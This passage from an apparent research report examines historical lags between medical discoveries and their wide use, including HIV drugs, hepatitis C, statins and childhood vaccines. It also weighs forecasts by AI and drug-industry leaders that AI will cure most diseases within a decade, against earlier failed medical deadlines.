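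An AI with access to Fleming's paper and the results from Paine's patients would have had good reason to pursue penicillin by 1931. It might also have found a better strain and production method sooner. Companies would still have had to build the fermentation tanks, which took two or three years even in wartime.

### HIV drugs: twenty years between rich and poor

French scientists identified HIV in 1983. The first drug, AZT, reached patients within four years, but its benefit faded as the virus became resistant. In 1996 doctors showed that combinations of three drugs could suppress HIV long term. The American death rate from AIDS fell by almost half the following year.

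About two thirds of people with HIV lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where almost nobody could pay $10,000 or more a year for the drugs. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year. Even so, only about 100,000 people in the region were receiving treatment at the end of 2003, out of roughly four million who urgently needed it. Some officials in rich countries doubted that African patients would follow a complicated pill schedule. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and Harvard researchers later estimated that his government's delays led to more than 330,000 deaths.

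HIV treatment spread much faster after donors created the Global Fund in 2002 and the American programme PEPFAR in 2003. Manufacturers combined the drugs into one daily pill, and nurses took over much of the work from doctors. In 2016, for the first time, more than half of all people with HIV were receiving treatment. By 2024 the share was 77 percent, and the standard combination cost less than $45 a year in poor countries.

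HIV treatment reached general use worldwide 20 years after the first working treatment and 13 years after large-scale funding began. Around 30 million people died of AIDS during those 20 years, many of them in places where few patients could get the drugs. Better science helped shorten the wait, because a single pill with few side effects is much easier to deliver than the original treatment, which could require 20 pills a day. But price and funding caused most of the gap between rich and poor countries.

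### Hepatitis C: a cure that the United States used slowly

Hepatitis C is a virus that slowly damages the liver. Scientists identified it in 1989, and for two decades the main treatment was interferon, which had severe side effects and cured only some patients. In December 2013 the FDA approved sofosbuvir. Treatments combining it with other drugs were soon curing more than 90 percent of patients in about 12 weeks.

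In the decade that followed, only about a third of Americans with diagnosed hepatitis C were cured. The treatment's list price was $84,000, and many insurers covered only patients who already had serious liver damage. Many other people did not know they were infected, because the virus can go decades without causing symptoms. Worldwide, about 20 percent of infected people had received treatment by the end of 2022.

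Egypt did far better against hepatitis C with much less money. It had one of the world's highest infection rates, partly because health workers had reused needles in an earlier campaign against a parasite. In 2014 the government negotiated a price of about $900 per patient for the drug, and local companies later made copies for under $100. Health workers then screened almost 50 million people in seven months of 2018 and 2019. Finding and curing each patient cost about $130. Within a decade, the share of Egyptians infected fell from about 10 percent to under 1 percent.

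A country with a modest income can deliver a cure quickly if its government makes this a priority and pays a low price. This suggests that a cheap AI-designed pill could also reach patients quickly.

### What held up the other advances

Monoclonal antibodies are identical copies of a single antibody, which can block one chosen target in the body. Scientists in Cambridge learned to make them in 1975, but the first ones came from mouse cells, and patients' immune systems attacked them. The FDA approved one in 1986 to stop patients rejecting transplanted kidneys. Doctors could not use them widely against cancer and arthritis until researchers had replaced most of the mouse protein with human protein. The drugs are expensive to make and usually need refrigeration. As of 2020, the United States, Canada and Europe accounted for about 80 percent of sales.

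GLP-1 drugs, now famous for weight loss, imitate a gut hormone. By 1987 researchers had shown that the hormone makes the human pancreas release insulin, but the body breaks it down within minutes. Pfizer abandoned a GLP-1 programme around 1990, partly because it doubted that patients would accept another injection besides insulin. The first GLP-1 drug, approved for diabetes in 2005, copied a longer-lasting molecule from lizard venom. By late 2025 about one in eight American adults was taking a GLP-1 drug. WHO expected that by 2030 the drugs would reach fewer than a tenth of the people who could benefit from them.

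Missing knowledge also caused most of the wait for mRNA vaccines. In 1990 American researchers injected mRNA into mice and found that their muscles made the protein it encoded. But mRNA caused inflammation and broke down quickly. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman solved the first problem in 2005 by altering one of mRNA's chemical letters, after Karikó had struggled for years to win grants. Other scientists had to develop fatty particles to carry the mRNA into cells. When the pandemic came, companies needed only 11 months to develop and test a vaccine. By the end of 2021 more than half the world's people had received at least one dose of some COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

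Antibiotics were slow to reach patients with stomach ulcers, partly because good evidence took years to produce and partly because doctors were slower to act on it than they should have been. In 1982 the Australians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren grew a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs. Most specialists thought acid and stress caused ulcers, so in 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria to show that they could make a healthy person ill. The first good trial showing that killing the bacteria kept ulcers away came in 1988. Among its 100 patients, ulcers returned within a year in 21 percent of those whose bacteria had gone and 84 percent of the rest. In 1995 only about 5 percent of American ulcer patients were receiving antibiotics.

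The wait for proof that statins save lives slowed their adoption. The FDA approved the first statin in 1987 because it lowered cholesterol, but many doctors doubted that this would help patients live longer. In 1994, a Scandinavian trial of 4,444 people with heart disease showed that a statin did. After about five years, 30 percent fewer patients had died in the statin group. By about 2010, slightly more than half of eligible Americans were taking a cholesterol drug. In a later survey of 41 low- and middle-income countries, only about a fifth of people who had already had a heart attack or stroke were taking a statin.

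### The 17-year average

Researchers often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced the figure to a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren. Of 135 recent articles that cited that paper, 77 cited it specifically for the 17-year figure.

The original paper is more complicated. Its average of 17 years came from several earlier studies that disagreed about what counted as reaching practice. Balas and Boren then did their own analysis of nine clinical areas, measuring the time from a landmark study until half of eligible patients received the recommended care. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, so they calculated:

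50 / 3.2 = 15.6 years

The evidence took 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 years passed before half of patients benefited. The calculation treats use as starting at zero when the landmark study appeared and then rising in a straight line. New treatments usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a straight line can be badly wrong for a particular treatment. The sample also consisted mainly of routine care such as vaccinations and eye examinations, which patients need repeatedly and which rarely save anyone from imminent death, so it is a poor guide to how fast a cure for cancer would spread.

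Newer estimates are only a little shorter. A study of five cancer control practices, summarised in *So what?*, found that they took an average of 15 years to go from landmark publication to 50 percent use. Advice from doctors to stop smoking took 13 years and mammography took 21. Villalobos, Damonte and Chambers (2026), in *The Evidence-Based Cancer Control Programs website*, also give about 15 years. But the study's sample was very small, and every practice in it had already passed 50 percent use. The average therefore excludes lung cancer screening, which was reaching fewer than 5 percent of eligible people at the time.

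Research Impact Canada's *17 years from research to impact* describes an analysis of examples that Hong Kong universities submitted to show the value of their work. The average lag from research to impact was 12 years in clinical medicine and 14 years across four health fields. Universities choose successful examples for such exercises, and only impact within a set period counts.

### From first description to a famous result

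In 2008, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and three colleagues measured an earlier part of the path, from the first publication or patent describing how to make or isolate a treatment to a study claiming it was effective. They included only treatments whose study was published between 1990 and 2004 and had been cited at least 1,000 times. The median time was 24 years, and the middle half of cases took between 14 and 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

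The figure is a poor measure of how quickly good ideas become good treatments, because it includes treatments whose benefits later studies contradicted or found to be smaller. The median for those was 44 years, compared with about 17 for the rest. Many of them were old substances such as vitamin E, which chemists had described decades before anyone claimed that it saved lives, so most of the delay in those cases was not spent developing a treatment.

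The 24-year figure also has an unusual endpoint, a highly cited study, which shows that researchers were paying attention to a treatment. Patients may have received it years earlier or much later, so adding the 24 years to the 17-year figure would count some years twice and miss others.

### What the famous cases leave out

All of these estimates, and all eleven cases in the first table, start with treatments that became well known and work backwards. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* instead worked forward from 101 findings published in leading basic science journals between 1979 and 1983. Their discoverers had presented them as very promising for medicine. By 2003, only five had led to a licensed treatment, and only one of those treatments was in wide use.

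After 20 years, most of the promising findings had not led to a treatment. Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later. Findings with an author from industry reached human studies about eight times as fast, although this may be because companies joined the most promising projects.

The choice of examples can also make delays look longer than they usually were. Writers retell the story of scurvy because the delay was so absurd, and they write less about advances that spread without trouble. For example, surgeons in Boston began using ether as an anaesthetic in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it before the end of the year.

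### Have the waits become shorter?

The discovery lags in the first table show no clear trend. The cure for hepatitis C took 24 years and mRNA vaccines took 30, both longer than penicillin. Recent discoveries are hard to compare with older ones because they can appear in the table only if they succeeded quickly. A discovery made in 2010 that leads to a cure in 2045, for example, can't be included yet.

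Childhood vaccines are a better test of worldwide adoption because WHO and UNICEF estimate every year how many infants receive each one. The dates below are approximate.

| Vaccine | First licensed | Half of the world's infants covered | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | 1963 | 1986 | 23 years |
| Hepatitis B | 1981 | 2004 | 23 years |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (a cause of meningitis) | 1987 | 2013 | 26 years |
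| Pneumococcal (pneumonia and meningitis) | 2000 | 2020 | 20 years |
| Rotavirus (severe diarrhoea) | 2006 | 2022 | 16 years |

The two newest vaccines spread somewhat faster, perhaps because Gavi, an international fund created in 2000, helps poor countries buy them. But even the fastest took 16 years, despite strong evidence and an existing system for vaccinating infants. COVID-19 vaccines reached half of the world's people in about one year, when governments treated the pandemic as an emergency. This suggests that much of the usual wait is avoidable, although few diseases have received that much money and attention.

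### Which causes AI could remove

| Cause of delay | Clear example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nobody knew how to stop mRNA causing inflammation | Shorten it greatly, if quick experiments can supply the answer |
| Slow experiments | The five-year statin trial | Shorten it little without a trusted surrogate |
| Disbelief | Antibiotics for ulcers | Help inside research teams, but less with doctors and governments |
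| Manufacture | Penicillin in 1941 | Improve methods quickly, though factories take time to build |
| Price | HIV drugs before 2001 | Lower production costs, but not force companies to lower prices |
| Weak health systems | Insulin in poor countries | Supply diagnosis and advice, but not clinics or refrigerators |
| Patients who do not take the treatment | Statins | Design treatments that need fewer doses |

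Missing knowledge explains a large part of most discovery lags in the first table, and it is the problem transformative AI should help with most. An AI in the early 1990s could have proposed altering the letters of mRNA, and laboratory workers could have tested the idea on cells within days. A two-decade discovery lag might shrink to the time needed for a few rounds of experiments and trials.

Disbelief would probably matter less if AI made most research decisions. Karikó's grant reviewers and Pfizer's managers in 1990 would then have been unable to stop a promising idea on their own. But a South African president delayed HIV treatment because he rejected strong evidence, and a better argument might not have persuaded him.

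A drug's price usually depends more on patents and bargaining than on the cost of production. The hepatitis C pills that sold for $84,000 in the United States cost perhaps $100 or $200 to make. An AI could find a different molecule with the same effect, and competition would push prices down, as it eventually did for hepatitis C. AI could also make active ingredients cheaper to produce, which would help more with antibodies and gene therapies because they are expensive to make.

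Many patients stop taking a drug even when insurance pays most of its cost. In a study of more than 140,000 older people in Ontario, where public insurance covered most of the cost of statins, only 40 percent of those who began after a heart attack or similar emergency were still taking them regularly two years later. Among people with no known heart disease, the figure was 25 percent. In one large study of Americans without diabetes, about two thirds of those who started a GLP-1 drug stopped within a year, often because of cost or side effects. Injections given once or twice a year would help patients who forget to take their drugs, and AI could probably design more of them. But even a one-time treatment can deter patients if it is unpleasant enough, as the slow uptake of the sickle cell treatment Casgevy shows.

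### Would half the benefits reach the poorest countries in ten years?

Amodei writes that developing medicines is too cumbersome, but that "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used." He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI's arrival.

The first claim is roughly right for rich countries when a treatment is easy to take and patients urgently need it. Insulin, penicillin, HIV drugs and COVID-19 vaccines all reached most eligible patients within about five years. The claim is much less accurate for prevention and for diseases without symptoms. After more than a decade, most Americans with hepatitis C had not been cured, and only about half of the people who should take a statin did. Worldwide, the claim is wrong on any timescale shorter than about 15 years.

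The second claim would require much faster delivery than has been normal. The childhood vaccines took 16 to 26 years to reach half of the world's infants, and the poorest countries were often among the last to introduce them. HIV drugs took 20 years to reach half of all patients. Amodei's 5 to 10 years also include the time to invent the treatments. If the first ones took four years to develop and approve, only one to six years would remain for delivery.

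He offers several reasons why the future could be different. AI could plan deliveries and choose the most effective health programmes. Health workers also might not need to reach each patient repeatedly if they had a single-dose malaria vaccine, or a genetic change that spreads through wild mosquitoes and wipes them out. These ideas are plausible for infectious diseases but would do little for cancer, heart disease or ageing, where health workers have to treat each person.

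Faster economic growth could help with every disease. Amodei calls growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries a "dream scenario" rather than the default. Ten years of such growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's annual income per person from about $2,000 to about $12,400, or somewhat less if the population grew. Governments could then afford many more clinics, but most of the extra money would come late in the decade.

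Amodei acknowledges that corruption, weak institutions and distrust could slow progress. He expects most people to accept new treatments eventually, because opposition to technology often has less effect than its loudness suggests. Uptake of the COVID-19 vaccines partly supports this view. About four in five Americans took at least one dose despite fierce political opposition, but many people died because the rest refused.

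His timetable is most realistic if the treatment is a cheap pill or injection and governments prepare for delivery before approval. Egypt needed about six years to bring hepatitis C under control after it negotiated a low price for the drugs. If a treatment for ageing cost $45 per person a year, as HIV drugs do today, treating the roughly 350 million adults in low-income countries would cost about $16 billion a year. That is around 40 percent of all the health aid that poor and middle-income countries received in 2025, and donors could afford it if they chose to. At $1,000 per person, the annual cost would be $350 billion, and the poorest countries would have to wait for the price to fall.

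## Forecasts by experts, companies and forecasters, and how earlier ones fared

Several heads of AI companies expect cures for most diseases within about ten years. Most of the drug executives and doctors who have replied think this is impossible or unlikely. They are partly talking about different events, because some forecasts are about when treatments will exist and others are about when diseases will disappear. Only some of the forecasts assume transformative AI. A treatment can exist for years before most patients receive it. HIV drugs, for example, took 20 years to reach half of the people who needed them.

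| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Event it concerns | Does it assume much stronger AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Mostly working treatments | Yes |
| April 2025 | Demis Hassabis | An end to disease, perhaps within about a decade | Unclear | Not stated |
| 23 September 2026 | Amodei | Curing most diseases within 5 to 10 years is possible | Probably working treatments | Only that AI is used at every stage of research |
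| 10 November 2026 | Amodei | Four groups of disease become "relics of the past" in under a decade | General use | Not stated |
| 19 November 2026 | Amodei | A century of scientific and medical progress in ten years | Mostly working treatments | Yes |
| 23 November 2026 | Vas Narasimhan | Average drug development falls from 12 years to 8 within a decade | Approval | No |

### What the AI companies predict

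Amodei's 2024 essay counted its timeline from the arrival of powerful AI and set a different goal for each disease, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out. In September 2026 he said it could be possible to cure most diseases in five to ten years if researchers used AI at every stage of their work, according to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

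In the November video for investors, Amodei dropped both the condition and the separate goals. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." The founders' letter to the same investors said only that AI would "potentially" cure such diseases, Constantin reports. Amodei had written in August that most people find it deceptive to say AI will cure cancer, according to Park in iNews24.

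He may still have had the condition in mind. In January 2025 he predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, in a remark quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who expects powerful AI that soon would see little difference between ten years after it arrives and ten years from today. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, he again said that the AI would have to be powerful enough.

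Taken literally, the forecast in the investor video runs until late 2036. At the industry's median pace, a drug that entered its first human trial on the day of the video would only just be approved by then. *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started its own drug programmes, but most have not reached human trials.

Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and founded the drug company Isomorphic Labs, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that an end to disease was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He has also suggested that AI could cut the time to develop a drug from about ten years to months or even weeks. Software might design a molecule that quickly, but the ten years include human trials.

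One of his shorter-term forecasts has already failed. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped that AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic would be in trials by the end of that year. The company still had not begun any human trials when it raised $5 billion in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Both men have an obvious commercial interest, since their companies depend on investors who believe that AI will transform medicine.

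### Replies from drug companies and doctors

Narasimhan, the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, also has a stake in AI. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to *AI十年內治癒癌症太樂觀！諾華執行長：新藥研發有望從12年縮短至8年* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. In an interview with the *Financial Times*, he rejected the prediction that AI will cure cancer in five to ten years. Zhao (2026) summarises his reasons in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期*. Novartis estimates that people understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body. Programming and language are much better understood, so AI models can learn and predict far more in those fields.

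The figure of 5 percent is a guess, because nobody knows how much there is to understand. Narasimhan's forecasts are more useful. Early drug discovery takes four years on average, and he says AI can save up to two of them. He expects the whole process to shrink from 12 years to 8 within a decade, so at least half of the saving would have to come from later stages. He also hopes the success rate of drugs entering human trials will rise from 8 to 12 percent. If both happened, each drug would take two-thirds as long to develop, and the same number of candidates would yield 1.5 times as many drugs.

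These numbers are for an industry with steadily improving tools. Narasimhan disagrees with the AI companies about how long it will take to fill the gaps in knowledge about the body. He thinks that if researchers could show that they reliably predict how a drug behaves in people, regulators might relax their requirements, and that would let AI speed up development dramatically. Until then, he thinks drugs will still have to be tested in animals and then in humans.

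Other executives were blunter. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, called Amodei's forecast "not likely" and wrote that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that takes longest. His post appears in Marcus's *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei. George Yancopoulos, Regeneron's chief scientist, said AI would not turn 15 years into five, according to *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

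Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex, dismissed rapid cures as "complete BS". Vertex had asked about 50 AI companies to analyse its data on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own. That result is a fair criticism of those companies' products, but weak evidence about an AI that outperforms the best human scientists.

Drug executives have an interest in doubting the AI companies, because their own firms would be worth less if newcomers could make better drugs quickly. They also expect to gain from AI. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wants to get twice as many good candidates through late-stage trials and that AI is already helping gradually, according to Newsroom America.

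Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies medical uses of AI, wrote on the day of the video that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible", though he also said he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as an admirer of Hassabis, who endorsed Topol's latest book.

"Impossible" is a strong word for the forecast if it concerns the first working treatments. MIT Technology Review also used the word, because drugs typically spend seven years in human testing. But that would leave three years for discovery, and the fastest drugs have gone from first dose to approval in less than three years. The objection is much stronger against Amodei's claim that the diseases will be gone, since patients would also have to receive the treatments.

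### What forecasting panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people about AI every month since June 2025. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, with no separate group of doctors or biologists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,400 members of the public.

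One medical question asks what share of sales of newly approved American drugs will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040:

| Group | Median forecast for 2040 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 45% |
| Experts | 25% |
| Public | 15% |

A quarter of the experts expected 50 percent or more, and another quarter expected 10 percent or less. Drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters were more optimistic about AI than the experts.

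If trials and review still take about ten years, most drugs approved in 2040 will have entered human testing around 2030. The answer to the question therefore depends largely on how many companies use AI to find drugs in the next few years. The question also measures a share of sales rather than a benefit to patients. AI could discover every new drug in 2040 without making people live longer, if the drugs were no better or more numerous than today's.

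LEAP also asked about a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI independently develops new cures for cancer, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The average expert gave this a 23 percent chance. That figure is for all of these achievements together, not cancer cures alone, and a cure developed by AI might still be years from general use.

The panel has already underestimated AI in mathematics. Its median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems, by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. This is a reason to expect AI to produce good ideas about disease sooner, but unlike proofs, treatments have to be tested in patients, which takes time.

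No large survey has asked biologists when ageing will be treatable. In a smaller survey published in 2024, Vadim Gladyshev and colleagues asked about 100 researchers at a conference on ageing what ageing is, what causes it and when it begins, and found no consensus on any of these questions. This disagreement is one reason an average of biologists' predicted dates might mean little.

Specialists can also be poor forecasters in their own field. In 2021 Daniel Benjamin, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues reported that cancer doctors who predicted the results of large trials did no better than if they had given every trial a 50 percent chance. Doctors know how trials work, so they have good reason to doubt a ten-year deadline, but that knowledge doesn't let them predict which treatments will succeed.

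Some structured forecasts are old enough to check. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the median dates that a panel of experts gave for future discoveries. The panel expected general immunisation against bacteria and viruses by 1994 and drugs that regrow organs and limbs by 2007, but neither exists. It also expected that doctors would be able to correct some hereditary defects by changing genes by 2000, and French doctors reported the first clearly successful gene therapy that year. The panel's median date for drugs that extend life by 50 years was 2050.

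### Deadlines for curing cancer

In a 1969 newspaper advertisement, campaigners quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying that "we are so close to a cure for cancer". They argued that America lacked only the money and planning that had put people on the Moon. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later, beginning what became known as the war on cancer. American officials and charities have since set several deadlines.

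| Goal | Set by | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquer cancer | Congress, 1970 | 1976 | The death rate rose until 1991 |
| Halve the death rate from its 1980 level | National Cancer Institute, 1980s | 2000 | It fell by about 4% |
| Halve the death rate from its 1990 level | American Cancer Society, 1996 | 2015 | It fell by 26% |
| Eliminate suffering and death from cancer | National Cancer Institute, 2003 | 2015 | About 596,000 Americans died of cancer that year |

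These death rates are adjusted for the ageing of the population. To meet the last goal, Andrew von Eschenbach, then the institute's director, hoped to turn cancer into a chronic disease that patients could live with, which would not require a cure. The death rate fell by about 17 percent between 2003 and 2015, partly because fewer people smoked.

The campaigners of 1969 were right about a few cancers. In the early 1960s, fewer than one in ten children with the most common childhood leukaemia survived for five years, and about nine in ten do now. For most cancers, money could not make up for how little scientists knew. They did not find the first mutation that drives a human cancer until 1982, more than a decade after Congress had called for victory over cancer by 1976.

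In 2012 the American government set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025. By then the best new drugs only modestly slowed patients' decline.

### Promises made for the human genome

In June 2000 scientists announced a first draft of the human genome. President Clinton said, without giving a date, that it would revolutionise "the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases." In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public genome project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick predicted genetic tests for as many as a dozen common conditions by 2010, and drugs designed from genetic knowledge for diabetes, high blood pressure and other common diseases by 2020.

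By 2010, companies sold genetic tests for many common conditions, but the tests predicted disease poorly and few doctors used them. Francis Collins acknowledged that year that the Human Genome Project had not yet directly affected most people's health care. By 2020, genetics had led to important drugs, including PCSK9 blockers for high cholesterol and several cancer treatments, but it had not transformed the treatment of diabetes or high blood pressure.

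DNA sequencing improved faster than almost anyone expected. Reading one person's genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later. Collins and McKusick were too optimistic about medicine because researchers who knew a gene's sequence still did not know what the gene does in a disease, or how to change it safely.

### De Grey's dates for defeating ageing

Aubrey de Grey, who popularised the idea of longevity escape velocity, wrote for the BBC in December 2004 that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. He expected all parts of his plan for repairing the damage of ageing to work in mice within ten years, and perhaps in humans ten years after that. Those dates passed in 2014 and 2024, and nobody has achieved either result.

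In 2021 de Grey gave a 50 percent chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036, about 15 years away. In 2004 he had forecast that a similar goal was about 20 years away, so the remaining time had shrunk by only about 5 years in 17. He says research has received much less money than he called for. More money might have helped, but a forecast that depends on funding cannot be tested if the funding never comes. Amodei's 2024 forecast would be equally hard to test if people could not agree on whether powerful AI had arrived.

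### The bet on a 150-year-old

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. Olshansky, the critic of radical life extension, disagreed, and each put $150 into an investment fund. In 2016 each added another $150. If someone reaches 150 by the year 2150 with their mind reasonably intact, Austad's heirs will receive the money; otherwise, Olshansky's heirs will.

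Neither side can have won yet, because the oldest people now alive were born around 1910, so nobody can turn 150 before about 2060. The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment of France, died at 122 in 1997.

Without a treatment for ageing, Austad would almost certainly lose his bet. About half of people aged 110 or more die each year, so the chance that a 110-year-old would live another 40 years is about one in a trillion. But he could win even if progress were very slow, because someone born in 2000 will be 70 in 2070, and a treatment that arrived then might still take them to 150. A person could therefore side with Austad and still expect no ageing treatment for the next forty years.

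Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, has turned the bet into the question "Will someone born before 2001 live to be 150?" Forecasters on the site improve by seeing the results of their predictions, but most of them will die before this question is settled, unless medical advances prove Austad right.

### Would transformative AI break the pattern?

A failure rate calculated from these cases would be misleading, because writers remember bold predictions that failed and nobody has kept a full list of medical forecasts. Pessimistic forecasts have also failed. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could never exceed about 65 years, a limit that women in New Zealand had already passed. In July 2020 Ken Frazier, then head of the drug company Merck, said that people who promised a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of the year were doing the public "a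 grave disservice". Britain and the United States authorised one that December.

Forecasts have done better when the treatment already existed. WHO gave its smallpox campaign ten years, and the campaign took almost exactly that long. WHO also aimed to have three million people in poorer countries on HIV drugs by the end of 2005, and reached that number in 2007. But the campaign that began in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000 is still going on, even though vaccines existed when it started.

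People who set deadlines for cures usually had a good reason to think their time was different. In 1971 the reason was a large increase in funding, and in 2000 it was the sequencing of the human genome. Each removed one obstacle but left others that researchers had underestimated. Transformative AI could do the same if it supplied unlimited reasoning but lacked data on how diseases develop in people.

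But an AI, unlike money or DNA sequences, could work on the next obstacle. After working out what a gene does, it could design a drug, look for reasons the drug might fail, and plan the experiment to find out. This is the best reason to expect first working treatments sooner than the record suggests. It applies less to forecasts that a disease will disappear, because the drug could still have to wait for the results of a five-year trial, or for a government to pay for it.
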